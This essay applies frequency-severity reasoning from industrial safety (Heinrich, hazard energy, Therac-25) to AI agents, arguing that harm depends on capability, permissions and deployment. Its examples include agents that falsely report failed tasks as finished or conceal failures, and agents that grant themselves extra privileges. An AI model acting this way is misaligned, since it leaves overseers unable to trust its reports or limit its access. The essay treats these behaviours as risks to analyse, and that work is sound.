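# Why the severity of AI misbehaviour depends on capability and access more than on its cause

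## What does frequency-severity reasoning assume about accidents?

Frequency-severity reasoning means judging a risk by how often a kind of accident happens (frequency) and how much harm each one does (severity). Frequency is measured per unit of exposure, such as an hour worked or a mile driven. Insurers price policies this way. For most of a century, safety engineers have also used a bolder version, in which they treat the number of small accidents at a workplace as a guide to the number of serious ones.

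The same reasoning is easy to apply to AI systems, because they misbehave often enough for people to count the cases. For example, a model may report that it finished a job it did not finish, or work around a restriction. Someone who concludes from a falling count that the danger is also falling is reasoning as a factory safety officer might. The conclusion follows only under certain assumptions, which usually go unstated.

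### Heinrich's triangle and Bird's

The bolder version goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929), he complained that insurers' lists of accident causes did not give the actual causes. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and caught his hand, the insurer recorded the cause as metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. Heinrich thought the cause was the worker's disregard of instructions. He wanted to distinguish the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, an unsafe practice (the cause) leads a worker to collide with a fixed object (the accident) and break an arm (the injury). He thought facts about the severity of the injury helped the people who set premiums but were "of little use in accident prevention".

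Two years later, in his book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich estimated that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. The accident triangle shows these numbers as layers, with the harmless accidents at the bottom. Manuele (2011) points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* that a "major" injury was any case that reached an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, while a minor one was a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. Most of the major injuries were nowhere near fatal.

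Heinrich concluded that a safety officer who studies only major injuries has very few cases to learn from, while the same causes produce hundreds of accidents that hurt no one. The 1931 edition stated that all 330 accidents had the same cause, and that the frequency of major injuries "varies directly with" the frequency of harmless accidents. The second edition described the 330 accidents as "similar" and "of the same kind", and the third added that they involved the same person. Heinrich gave no reason for these changes, and nobody has found his original data. Manuele doubts that suitable data ever existed. The fourth edition mentions a study of some 5,000 cases, but more than 4,500 of them would have to be files on accidents without an injury, and firms rarely opened such files.

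According to Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Frank Bird of the Insurance Company of North America analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies, across many industries and types of accident. His triangle has four layers: 1 serious or disabling injury, 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. Bird thought it foolish to spend all one's effort on the one serious injury when there were 630 damage-only and no-loss incidents to work with. According to Rebbitt (2014), in *Pyramid Power*, Bird and George Germain later asserted that a firm which reports, investigates and prevents minor incidents will shrink the whole triangle and cut serious incidents in proportion.

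That promise goes well beyond the ratio. The safety consultant Krause (2011), in *Accidents just happen?*, separates a descriptive claim from a predictive one. The descriptive claim is that minor events outnumber major ones, which hardly anyone disputes. The predictive claim, that fewer minor events will mean proportionately fewer major ones, can be false even if the descriptive claim is true. Krause's examples are a back strain from lifting, which has little potential to kill, and a fall from a height, which has a lot. A warehouse that buys lifting aids may record far fewer injuries without reducing the risk of falls for the people who repair its roof. Researchers who have tested the predictive claim disagree about it, but the arithmetic alone shows what it assumes.

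### The arithmetic

The basic model is a single multiplication:

expected loss = expected number of events × mean harm per event

Actuaries use frequency-severity reasoning daily. The textbook *Basic Ratemaking* (2016) gives the average loss per unit of exposure, which insurers call the pure premium, as frequency times severity. This always holds for a past year. Claims per car multiplied by cost per claim equals cost per car, because the number of claims cancels out. Problems arise when someone forecasts losses by changing one factor and holding the other fixed.

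Suppose a firm has 3,300 accidents a year in Heinrich's proportions, and that a major injury counts as 100 units of harm, a minor one as 1 and a harmless accident as 0. These weights are invented, but any large gap between major and minor injuries would work. The firm could halve its accidents by making every kind half as common, or it could get the whole reduction from tidier floors and lifting aids. In the second case, the number of major injuries stays the same, because they all come from work at height, which is no safer than before.

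| | Before | Even halving | Halving that misses work at height |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 3,300 | 1,650 | 1,650 |
| Major injuries | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Minor injuries | 290 | 145 | 145 |
| No injury | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,495 |
| Total harm (units) | 1,290 | 645 | 1,145 |
| Mean harm per accident | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The last two columns have the same accident frequency. A manager who multiplied that frequency by the old mean harm per accident would expect 645 units of harm in both cases. In the second case, the actual total is 500 units higher, only 11 per cent below the original, because the share of accidents that cause major injuries has doubled from 1 in 330 to 1 in 165. Halving all accidents halves the major ones only if that share stays the same.

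### What has to hold still

So the forecast needs a stable spread of severities. Wright's main complaint about the ratio studies is that we can't tell from Heinrich's or Bird's figures whether the ratio would be the same the next year or only describes the years they studied. The ratio does vary between industries. Rebbitt reproduces British figures that give 48 non-injury incidents per reportable injury in food manufacture and 3,569 in construction. A company that moved from one industry to the other would change its spread of severities without anyone becoming more or less careful.

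The forecast also needs the events in the count to be similar, which may be what Heinrich was trying to specify when he kept rewording his definition. Manuele imagines a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor and backs into an unguarded opening. Heinrich's ratio would give the man ten chances in eleven of being unhurt, which is absurd because it applies an average over stumbles, bumps and falls to one particular fall. Railway maintenance is a real example. Wright observes that an accident on the track tends to be either a near miss or a death, so few events fall in the middle of the triangle for these workers.

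One fix, which Wright credits to the safety researcher Andrew Hale, is to draw a separate pyramid for each kind of accident sequence. That seems right, but Hale did not say what makes two sequences similar. Grouping accidents by job (train driving, signalling) would give different ratios from the same records than grouping them by event (a train passing a red signal).

Finally, frequency-severity reasoning assumes that the number of events does not depend on how bad they are. Blier-Wong, Cossette and Marceau (2022), in *Collective risk models with FGM dependence*, give the standard result, known as Wald's formula. If the number of claims, N, and the size of a claim, X, are independent, then the expected total, E[S], equals E[N] × E[X], the expected number of claims times the expected size of a claim. If they are dependent, the two sides may differ, and one has to work out the mean size separately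 for each possible number of claims and then add up. Researchers have found reason in insurers' data to doubt independence, and Blier-Wong and colleagues show by numerical examples that even weak links between the individual quantities can add up to a large change in the expected total.

Multiplying a new accident frequency by the old average severity can give the wrong forecast. Suppose a building site has calm months, with 2 accidents of 1 unit of harm each, and equally many rushed months, with 10 accidents of 5 units each. The average month has 6 accidents and 26 units of harm, or about 4.3 units per accident. If management ends the rushing, frequency drops from 6 to 2, and multiplying 2 by the old average severity predicts nearly 9 units a month. The site will actually have 2. The forecast is too high in this case, but it would be too low if the worst accidents happened in the calm months.

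In some lines of insurance, the contract sets the severity of a loss. The open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) notes that a life insurance policy often states the benefit in advance, whereas under most home or car policies the size of the loss is unknown until the accident happens. A life insurer can therefore concentrate on how often people die. No contract sets the severity of an industrial accident, and the factor usually proposed instead is hazard energy, the physical energy (of motion, height, pressure, heat, electricity or chemicals) that injures people when it is released. Manuele, a strong critic of the triangle, accepts that frequent accidents may point to severe ones where a high energy source is present.

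### Same cause, different harm

Heinrich's claim that minor and major accidents of a similar kind arise from the same causes is now called the common cause hypothesis. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, word it more loosely, saying that similar networks of influencing factors lie behind both near misses and adverse outcomes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, treat it as one of the triangle's two basic tenets, along with the ratio.

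People often conflate the two tenets, and Wright, whose own railway data gave the hypothesis qualified support, spends much of her first chapter separating them. A ratio between minor and major accidents is not evidence that they share causes, and a changing ratio does not show that their causes differ. At an open level crossing, for example, the frequency of accidents depends on how often trains and vehicles meet and how often something goes wrong when they do, such as a driver trying to beat the train. The severity of a collision depends on the train's speed and weight, the type of vehicle and the number of passengers, which are all unrelated to why the driver tried to cross.

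Her other example, a train driver passing a signal at danger, is even closer to the problem with AI. Whether the lapse could cause a collision depends on where the signal is. At some places the track layout rules out any conflict with another train, and the railway records the incident as having no potential for damage or death, even though the same lapse by the same driver could end in a collision at another signal.

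The common cause hypothesis is less helpful to a forecaster than it looks. Even in its strongest form, the 1931 version in which 330 accidents share a single cause, those accidents have three different outcomes, so something other than the cause must determine how severe each one is. Heinrich could leave that factor unexamined as long as the proportions of the outcomes stayed the same, and a safety officer could then treat severity as a matter of chance with known odds. A forecaster who knows the cause can tell how many accidents to expect, but not whether those odds will be the same next year.

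### The terms for AI

For an AI system, we can identify much of what determines whether an accident is minor or severe. For example, a dental practice might use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through software tools, to tidy up its patient records.

- **Disposition** is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. (Many papers say "propensity".) This agent tends to report success when a task has failed.
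- **Capability** is what a model can do when it tries, under good conditions. The agent can write and run database commands without help.
- An **affordance** is a resource or opportunity in its surroundings through which a model can affect the world. Here it is a live connection to the patient database.
- A **permission** is an authorisation to use an affordance. The practice may let the agent only read records through that connection, or may let it delete them as well.
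- **Deployment context** is the use a system is put to and the environment in which it runs: a small practice, with a receptionist who knows most of the patients and a backup every night.

The practice manager asks the agent to find and merge duplicate records. It hits an error halfway through but reports that the job is done. If the agent can only read records, it produces a list of suggested merges, the receptionist notices that the list stops at the letter M, and the practice loses ten minutes. If it can also delete records, it may have removed old ones without finishing the new ones, and because it reported success, nobody has a reason to check before patients start arriving. If the same agent were working on a hospital's medication records, the missing entry could be a patient's allergy.

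The agent has the same disposition in all three cases, and if it fails equally often in each, false reports are equally frequent. The second case differs in a permission and the third in the deployment context, and a manager can change either in an afternoon.

Capability also changes, though more slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and agents have since gone well past that. If a newer model keeps reporting failed work as finished, last year's count may still be a fair measure of how often this will happen, but each false report now covers a bigger piece of work. The even halving in the table was correct because mean harm per accident stayed at 0.39. Nothing obvious keeps it there for an agent like this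 one, since severity can change while the cause does not.

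## Does hazard energy fix how bad an industrial accident is?

The evidence supports the view that the energy in a hazard puts a rough upper limit on the harm an industrial accident can do, and that several other factors determine how much of that harm occurs. This limit keeps severity fairly steady across different causes. A roofer may slip because he is tired, careless or badly trained, but his injuries depend mostly on how far he falls, and anyone can measure that height before he climbs up. If energy alone determined severity, a safety officer could work out how bad each kind of accident would be, and would need accident counts only to learn how often it happened.

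### Injury as a transfer of energy

Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, complained that accident prevention had traditionally concentrated on trying to change human behaviour, and that these attempts commonly failed. They wanted to study injuries as doctors study diseases, by asking what does the damage. They credited the first quantitative work on injury as an exchange of energy to De Haven, who analysed in 1942 how people had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet.

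According to *Injuries are not accidents* (Bonilla-Escobar and Gutiérrez, 2014), the experimental psychologist J. J. Gibson was the first to define the agents of injury clearly, in 1961. In epidemiology, an agent is what directly causes a disease, such as the polio virus. Gibson's agents were mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical energy, which excludes lathes and ladders. A lathe is more like the swimming pools that parents kept their children away from during polio epidemics, a place where people are exposed to the agent.

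William Haddon, a physician who had earlier led the US government's highway safety agency, developed the idea into a general theory in papers of 1970 and 1973. According to the summary in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009), energy damages the body when it arrives in quantities or at rates that the body cannot withstand. Drowning and poisoning fit the theory less neatly because nothing strikes or burns the victim, so Baker and Haddon treated them as analogous to energy damage.

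The theory lets people estimate severity before any accident. They can work out a hazard's energy from facts such as the weight of a load, the height of a platform or the pressure in a pipe, and use medical evidence to estimate roughly how much a body can take. Neither depends on why the energy escapes. *Energy-based safety risk management* (Alexander, Hallowell and Gambatese, 2015) uses this separation to define risk. It defines the severity of a possible accident by comparing its energy with the resilience of the body part it would hit, and includes human, social and technological factors in the likelihood that the energy would reach anybody. In Heinrich's terms, an unsafe practice would then affect how many accidents happen, and energy would affect how many of them are major.

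### How well energy predicts severity

Hallowell, Alexander and Gambatese (2017), in *Energy-based safety risk assessment*, tested the theory on more than 500 injury reports from national databases and private companies. They estimated the energy using only what each report said about the work and its surroundings, so that a broken back, for example, could not lead them to assume a longer fall. They then used analysis of variance to test whether the average energy differed between levels of injury by more than the scatter within each level would explain.

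The averages did differ, and Hallowell and colleagues call energy magnitude a strong predictor of severity. Energy intensity, the energy divided by the area of contact with the body, also predicted severity well but took much more calculation. *PSIF Presentation*, from EEI, the trade association of US electric utilities, charts the study's results across four levels of injury: first aid, medical case, lost work time, and fatal or disabling. The chart shows energy on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the number of joules by the same factor. This suits the wide range of energies, since a falling girder can have thousands of times the energy of a dropped spanner.

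This result needs care when used for forecasting, because the study starts from injuries of a given severity and looks at how much energy was involved, while a safety officer starts from the energy and wants to know how likely a death is. For example, if 95 of 100 fatal accidents in an industry involved high energy, but workers came into contact with high energy 5,000 times over the same period, fewer than 2 per cent of those contacts killed anybody. The study also used only injury reports, so it would not include a load that fell and missed everyone.

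The people who wrote the original reports knew how each accident had ended, so they may also have recorded the height of a fall more carefully when somebody had died. An earlier version of the study by Alexander and colleagues had a similar weakness. They combined 40 random reports, from about 7,250 supplied by 281 construction organisations, with a random sample of US government investigations into workplace deaths. Many of the fatal cases therefore came from a different source and were written up differently. They described their theory as only tentatively confirmed. The 2017 study is much larger, but it still combined national databases with company records.

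### What 1,500 joules looks like

Hallowell has since turned the finding into a rule of thumb. In EHS Today's *Breaking the SIF Plateau with Energy-Based Safety* (2025), he puts the threshold for a high-energy hazard at about 1,500 joules. ("SIF" stands for serious injuries and fatalities.) Workers do not have to calculate anything on site, since they can use a set of icons for common high-energy hazards, but the calculation is easy for anything that falls:

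energy in joules = mass in kilograms × 9.8 × height in metres

The 9.8 is the acceleration due to gravity, in metres per second squared.

| What falls | Height | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg hammer | 2 m | 20 J |
| 1 kg hammer | 20 m | 196 J |
| 25 kg bag of cement | 6 m | 1,470 J |
| 80 kg worker | 1 m | 784 J |
| 80 kg worker | 1.9 m | 1,490 J |
| 80 kg worker | 6 m | 4,704 J |

An 80 kg worker reaches the 1,500-joule threshold at a height of about 1.9 metres, which is roughly where most people would start to worry about a fall. The cement reaches it at a little over 6 metres, and the hammer at about 153 metres. The rule looks wrong for the hammer, because a hammer that falls 20 metres lands at about 70 kilometres per hour and can kill a person without a helmet, although its energy is far below the threshold. That energy is concentrated on a few square centimetres of skull, which is why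 Hallowell and colleagues also measured energy intensity.

The threshold doesn't carry over to every form of energy either. SLAC's *Hazardous Energy Thresholds* (2025), a safety document from a US particle accelerator laboratory, lists 10 joules of stored energy among the limits the laboratory has historically applied to electrical work, which is 150 times lower. A joule of electricity through the heart affects the body very differently from a joule of impact on the shoulder.

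Hallowell writes that contact with more than 1,500 joules is "far more likely" to cause a serious injury or death, and also that beyond this threshold such an outcome becomes the likely one. The second claim is much stronger. If the risk rose from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, serious injury or death would be far more likely, but most people would still escape it. Data on road crashes give a rough way to check the stronger claim.

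### The pedestrian curve

Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, studied 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Investigators had estimated the speed of each impact from physical evidence, computer reconstructions or the vehicle's data recorder. Severe crashes are over-represented in databases of such investigations, so Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match national figures. They fitted a curve relating impact speed to the probability of injury.

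The chance of at least a moderate injury reached 50 per cent at 35 kilometres per hour, of at least a serious injury at 49, and of death at 68. Each extra kilometre per hour multiplied the odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by about 1.13, which compounds to a factor of about 3.4 over 10 kilometres per hour. Small changes in speed therefore have a large effect on severity. Slowing an impact from 50 to 40 kilometres per hour cuts the estimated risk of serious injury from 62 per cent to 37 per cent.

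The energy theory predicts this. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so speed matters more than mass, as Davis points out in *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety*. The curve also gives the probability of each injury from the speed of the impact, which is what a forecaster needs.

Pedestrian crash data do not fit the stronger reading of the 1,500-joule threshold very well. If a car hits an 80 kg pedestrian and pushes him up to its own speed, he gains about 1,500 joules at 22 kilometres per hour. Monfort and Mueller put the risk of serious injury at only 10 per cent at 24 kilometres per hour. The pedestrian gains about 7,400 joules at the speed where the risk of serious injury reaches 50 per cent, and about 3,800 joules at the speed where the risk of moderate injury does. The calculation is crude, because it leaves out the second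 impact with the road and because factory accidents differ from street collisions. Still, it suggests that 1,500 joules works better as a warning sign than as the point where serious injury becomes probable.

In the same data, the risk of injury depended on the height of the vehicle's hood as well as on energy. Monfort and Mueller measured the height of the hood's front edge, which was 75 centimetres for the median car and 109 for the median pickup. In an impact at 24 kilometres per hour, the risk of serious injury was 9.4 per cent at the car's hood height and 11 per cent at the pickup's. At 56 kilometres per hour, the risks were 52 and 91 per cent.

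The difference comes mainly from where the energy goes. A tall, flat front hits the torso and tends to throw the pedestrian forward, where the vehicle may run over him, while a low front tends to roll him onto the hood. A pickup's extra weight can't explain much of the difference, since either vehicle far outweighs a person and pushes him to nearly its own speed. Only 18 of the 202 vehicles were pickups, and the effect of height on deaths was not statistically significant, so the 91 per cent is probably not precise. But shape clearly matters as well as speed, and older pedestrians also suffered worse injuries at the same speed.

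### What else decides the harm

Some people have survived energies far above Hallowell's threshold. Baker and Haddon cite Stapp, who strapped himself into a test vehicle and slowed from 632 miles per hour to a standstill in 1.4 seconds without permanent injury. If he weighed 80 kilograms, his body lost about 3.2 million joules of kinetic energy, more than 2,000 times the threshold. He survived because the harness spread the force over his body and the braking spread it over time. Haddon included the rate of energy transfer in his theory for this reason, but a rule based only on joules leaves it out.

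*Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* lists Haddon's ten strategies for reducing harm. Only two of them, eliminating the hazard and reducing its amount, necessarily lower the energy. The others include preventing its release, putting a barrier in the way, strengthening the person and treating the injury afterwards. An engineer who used these could make an accident much less severe without changing any load, height or voltage.

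Barriers have the largest effect. A worker who falls from a 6-metre roof hits the ground with about 4,700 joules of energy. If a lifeline stops him after half a metre, his body absorbs only about 400 joules, which the harness spreads out. Hallowell calls a safeguard like this a direct control if it targets the particular energy, is strong enough to limit it and still works when somebody makes a mistake. He does not count a warning sign, because a distracted worker can walk past it.

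The body's own resistance can vary even more. According to EFCOG's *Electrical Severity Measurement Tool*, a scoring guide for contractors at US Department of Energy sites, there are probably hundreds of 120-volt shocks through dry hands in the United States every day, for example from pushing in a plug, and they very rarely cause harm. In wet surroundings the same voltage can kill, because wet skin lets more current through. The voltage alone therefore shows that a shock could be fatal, but not whether it is likely to be.

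Energy per person is also a poor predictor of how many people an accident will affect. In 1996, staff at a hospital in San José, Costa Rica, miscalculated the dose rate of a new radiation source for cancer treatment. They gave 115 patients too much radiation over about five weeks before anyone noticed, and at least 13 died of it. The source's energy was the same throughout, but if someone had checked the figures on the first morning, the miscalculation would have harmed a few people at most.

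Chain reactions are harder to assess, because the energy that starts an accident may be tiny compared with the energy it releases. A static spark of less than a thousandth of a joule can ignite petrol vapour, and a litre of petrol releases some 30 million joules as it burns. A safety engineer must therefore count all the energy an accident could release, including the energy in neighbouring tanks. Deciding where to stop counting takes judgement about the whole site. Parking a fuel lorry next to a workshop can change the total, even if nothing in the workshop changes.

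### Software has no energy of its own

Even with these complications, an estimate of an industrial accident's severity starts from a physical quantity. A program has no weight, voltage or pressure, so nobody can work out the severity of a programming error from the program alone. In two cases that show this, engineers moved faulty software from one machine to another and got a very different result.

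On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's position and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One routine aligned the sensors before lift-off and had no use afterwards, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it that way for earlier Ariane rockets so that launch teams could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. The teams had used this feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it.

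The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read a diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

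Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and had protected four. They deliberately left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's load down, because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning held for the velocity figure on Ariane 4. But the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

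Ariane is a slightly awkward example for the question of severity, though. On Ariane 4 the fault was in the code, but the number never overflowed. The new trajectory made it overflow on the first flight, so the frequency of the error changed as well as its consequences. A pair of radiotherapy machines is a better example because only the consequences differed.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 could each treat a patient with an electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, they fired a far stronger electron beam at a target and passed the X-rays through a filter that weakened and evened them out. If the strong beam came on while the target and filter were out of the way, the patient would get a massive overdose. On the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25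 and relied on software checks, as Leveson explains in *Medical Devices*, an account of the accidents in her book *Safeware*.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive radiation overdoses to six people. One was a man in Tyler, Texas, who died five months after his ninth treatment, in March 1986. At that treatment, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected it within seconds and started the beam. The machine stopped with an unexplained error code and indicated that it had delivered too little radiation, so she pressed the key to continue. Such pauses were common and had previously caused only inconvenience. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads over a very small area in less than a second.

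Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that the Therac-20 contained the same software error, but no patient was injured because hardware interlocks limited its consequences. The manufacturer and its customers did not recognise the problem in this older machine until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's injury record would not have revealed the error, so it would have been a poor reason to trust the code on a machine without those interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

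The manufacturer first tried to correct individual errors, but after another overdose the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable that carries the target and filter. The final changes also included a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official, Miller, who could not say with certainty that every dangerous software error had been found but was confident that the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic consequences. With working interlocks, he did not need to know precisely how often the software would fail.

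The Ariane programme made both kinds of change. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, which removes the particular error. They would also stop the unit from shutting down its processor when it detects a fault, which limits the damage from errors nobody has found yet.

### A limit that people can usually see

In both cases, the machine still limited the harm. The worst the Ariane error could do was destroy the rocket and its cargo and drop the wreckage on whatever lay below. An engineer could have worked that out before launch without reading the software. The debris fell across about 12 square kilometres, nearly all of it mangrove swamp or savanna.

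The Therac-25 had a limit of this kind too. Leveson notes that its X-ray mode used about 100 times as much beam current as its electron mode, and the Tyler patient received roughly 90 to 140 times his prescribed dose. The match is only approximate, because the beam was also more concentrated than it should have been, but someone who knew the hardware could have predicted an overdose of about that size. A few joules were enough to kill the patient, since a dose of 25,000 rads is 250 joules per kilogram and the beam passed through perhaps ten or twenty grams of tissue. The machine's specification would have been a good guide to the harm, unlike the general threshold of 1,500, which would have been useless here.

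So energy doesn't fix the severity of an industrial accident, but people can usually use it to identify the dangers. The limit is often marked on the equipment, as with a crane's maximum load or a transformer's voltage. Hallowell warns that people notice gravity and motion easily but overlook pressure, electrical and chemical energy. Those can still be measured, though, and an inspector who finds a high-pressure pipe today can expect to find it there next month.

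The limit also tends to change slowly. To expose roofers to a longer fall, a firm has to take on a taller building, and to lift heavier loads, it has to buy or hire a bigger crane. Both cost money and leave something an inspector can see. Safeguards can disappear faster, since a worker can unclip a lifeline in a second, but the drop beneath him stays the same. A count of accidents can therefore be useful on a site where the work and its protections have not changed much.

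The dental practice's AI agent has no equivalent of a painted maximum load. The practice can raise the maximum possible harm by changing a setting, and the developer may raise it by supplying a more capable model. Neither has to install anything an inspector would notice.

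## How do capability, permissions and deployment set the harm an AI can do?

A model's disposition mostly affects how often it misbehaves. The amount of harm that follows depends on what the model can do, what people have connected it to, what they let it do there and how soon somebody notices a mistake. Of these factors, only capability is built into the model, and the people who run the system control most of the others.

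### Adding up harm over deployments

A single AI model may do many kinds of work for many customers at once, so the basic formula, number of events times mean harm, needs a separate term for each deployment:

expected harm = the sum, over all deployments, of (tasks run × chance per task that the disposition shows itself × mean harm when it does)

In symbols, L = Σ (N × p × h), where each deployment has its own values of N, p and h.

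The number of tasks, N, depends on how much work customers give the AI. The chance of misbehaviour per task, p, is the closest of the three to a property of the model, but it also varies with the work, because an agent that hides its failures has more failures to hide when the tasks are hard. The mean harm, h, depends partly on the model's capability and partly on its surroundings.

| Factor | Belongs to | Mainly affects |
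|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Model | p |
| Capability | Model | p and h |
| Affordances and permissions | Surroundings | h |
| Deployment context | Surroundings | h |
| Number of copies running | Surroundings | N |
| Time until someone notices and reverses the harm | Mostly surroundings | h |

The division between a model and its surroundings is not sharp. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) separate system factors, such as training data, from contextual factors, such as the task and the tools, but acknowledge that the line between them can blur. They note that a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour, is part of the system but also encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise investigators to classify a factor in whichever way best helps them find a remedy, which seems sensible here too.

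### One agent, two mixes of work

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent conceals failed work once in every 1,000 tasks, and customers give it 100,000 tasks a year. At first, 99 per cent of the tasks are hobby scripts, where a concealed failure costs $50 of somebody's time. The rest are changes to companies' billing systems, where a concealed failure costs $200,000. Later, the share of hobby scripts falls to 80 per cent because more companies start using the agent.

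| | 99/1 mix | 80/20 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby tasks | 99,000 | 80,000 |
| Billing tasks | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Concealed failures in hobby scripts | 99 | 80 |
| Concealed failures in billing systems | 1 | 20 |
| Ratio of minor to major events | 99:1 | 4:1 |
| Expected loss | $204,950 | $4,004,000 |
| Mean loss per concealed failure | $2,050 | $40,040 |

The agent conceals 100 failures in both columns, so a developer who tracked only that number would miss the roughly twentyfold rise in expected loss. To reverse that rise by improving the agent alone, the developer would have to make concealment about twenty times rarer, or roughly once in 19,500 tasks.

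The 99:1 ratio reflects only what customers use the agent for, although it looks like the bottom and top of an accident triangle. One year's records could also hide the risk of a billing failure. With 1,000 billing tasks a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of concealment in each, there is a 37 per cent chance of no billing failure that year. The developer's records would then show about 99 concealed failures at $50 each, and the agent would look very cheap to insure.

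An average rate can mislead even if the mix stays the same. Suppose billing tasks are harder, and the agent conceals failures in them three times as often as in hobby scripts. In the 99/1 mix, that means 3 concealed billing failures instead of 1. The overall rate rises by only 2 per cent, from 100 cases to 102, but the expected loss nearly triples to $604,950. This is why the formula has a separate p for each deployment.

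Developers have some information about the real mix of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through its public API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. This shows which fields use agents but not how much is at stake, since a hobby script and a billing system both count as software engineering. A forecaster would need to know the stakes, which are much harder to learn from usage logs.

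### What sets the cost of one failure

Capability determines which harms are possible with a given amount of access. An AI agent at a dental practice that cannot write a working database command will not delete any records, even if it has permission to. A more capable agent with the same access could restructure the whole database overnight.

A model's affordances determine which of its capabilities it can use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give email as an example. A model may know how to write to strangers, but it cannot email them until somebody connects it to a mail system. Some affordances also lead to others. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage their passwords may be able to give itself more computing power or privileges.

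IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's digital development authority, highlights agents that use a computer and browser as a person would, by scrolling, clicking and typing. A company that gives an agent a few specific tools can list everything those tools do, but nobody can list everything a person could do with a browser.

Permissions further limit the harm a model can do. Stix and colleagues describe a model that can open a social media site and read the posts but is not authorised to publish any. The reverse also happens, when a model is authorised to publish but cannot reach the site. It needs both access and authorisation to post. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a possible cause of incidents, partly because an attacker who takes over an agent gets whatever access the agent had.

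The harm an action does to people depends on the deployment context. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses of AI, scanning archived documents and helping to select targets. The environment is the same in both, but they call only the second a high-stakes context. They point out that a malfunction there is more likely to be severe but not necessarily more likely to happen, so in the formula h goes up while p may not change.

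Running more copies of an AI mainly increases N. If the copies fail independently, ten times as many copies produce about ten times as many failures. A firm that wants ten times as many clerks must recruit and train them, but it may be able to get ten times as many agents by raising a spending limit. Running many copies can also create new kinds of harm, because many agents sending requests at once can overwhelm an outside system that could easily handle one.

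Time matters because many errors keep doing damage until somebody stops them. Suppose the $200,000 billing failure consists of wrong invoices that cost $10,000 a day for 20 days. A nightly check that catches the error after one day would cut the loss to $10,000. With that check at every billing customer, the 80/20 mix has an expected loss of $204,000, slightly less than the 99/1 mix had without it. The check cancels the whole twentyfold increase without changing how often the agent conceals its failures.

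A tendency to conceal failures is especially harmful because it delays their discovery. Two agents that fail equally often can have very different values of h if only one of them admits its failures.

Some actions are also hard to undo after somebody notices. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the company. Stix and colleagues treat this as a separate dimension of harm. They rate scenarios by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and by persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

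IMDA's guide includes a case study of Dayos, an office-automation software company that puts most of this into practice. Dayos scored each type of request to its IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so we can't tell how well the system works, but Dayos could design it without knowing much about the agent's disposition.

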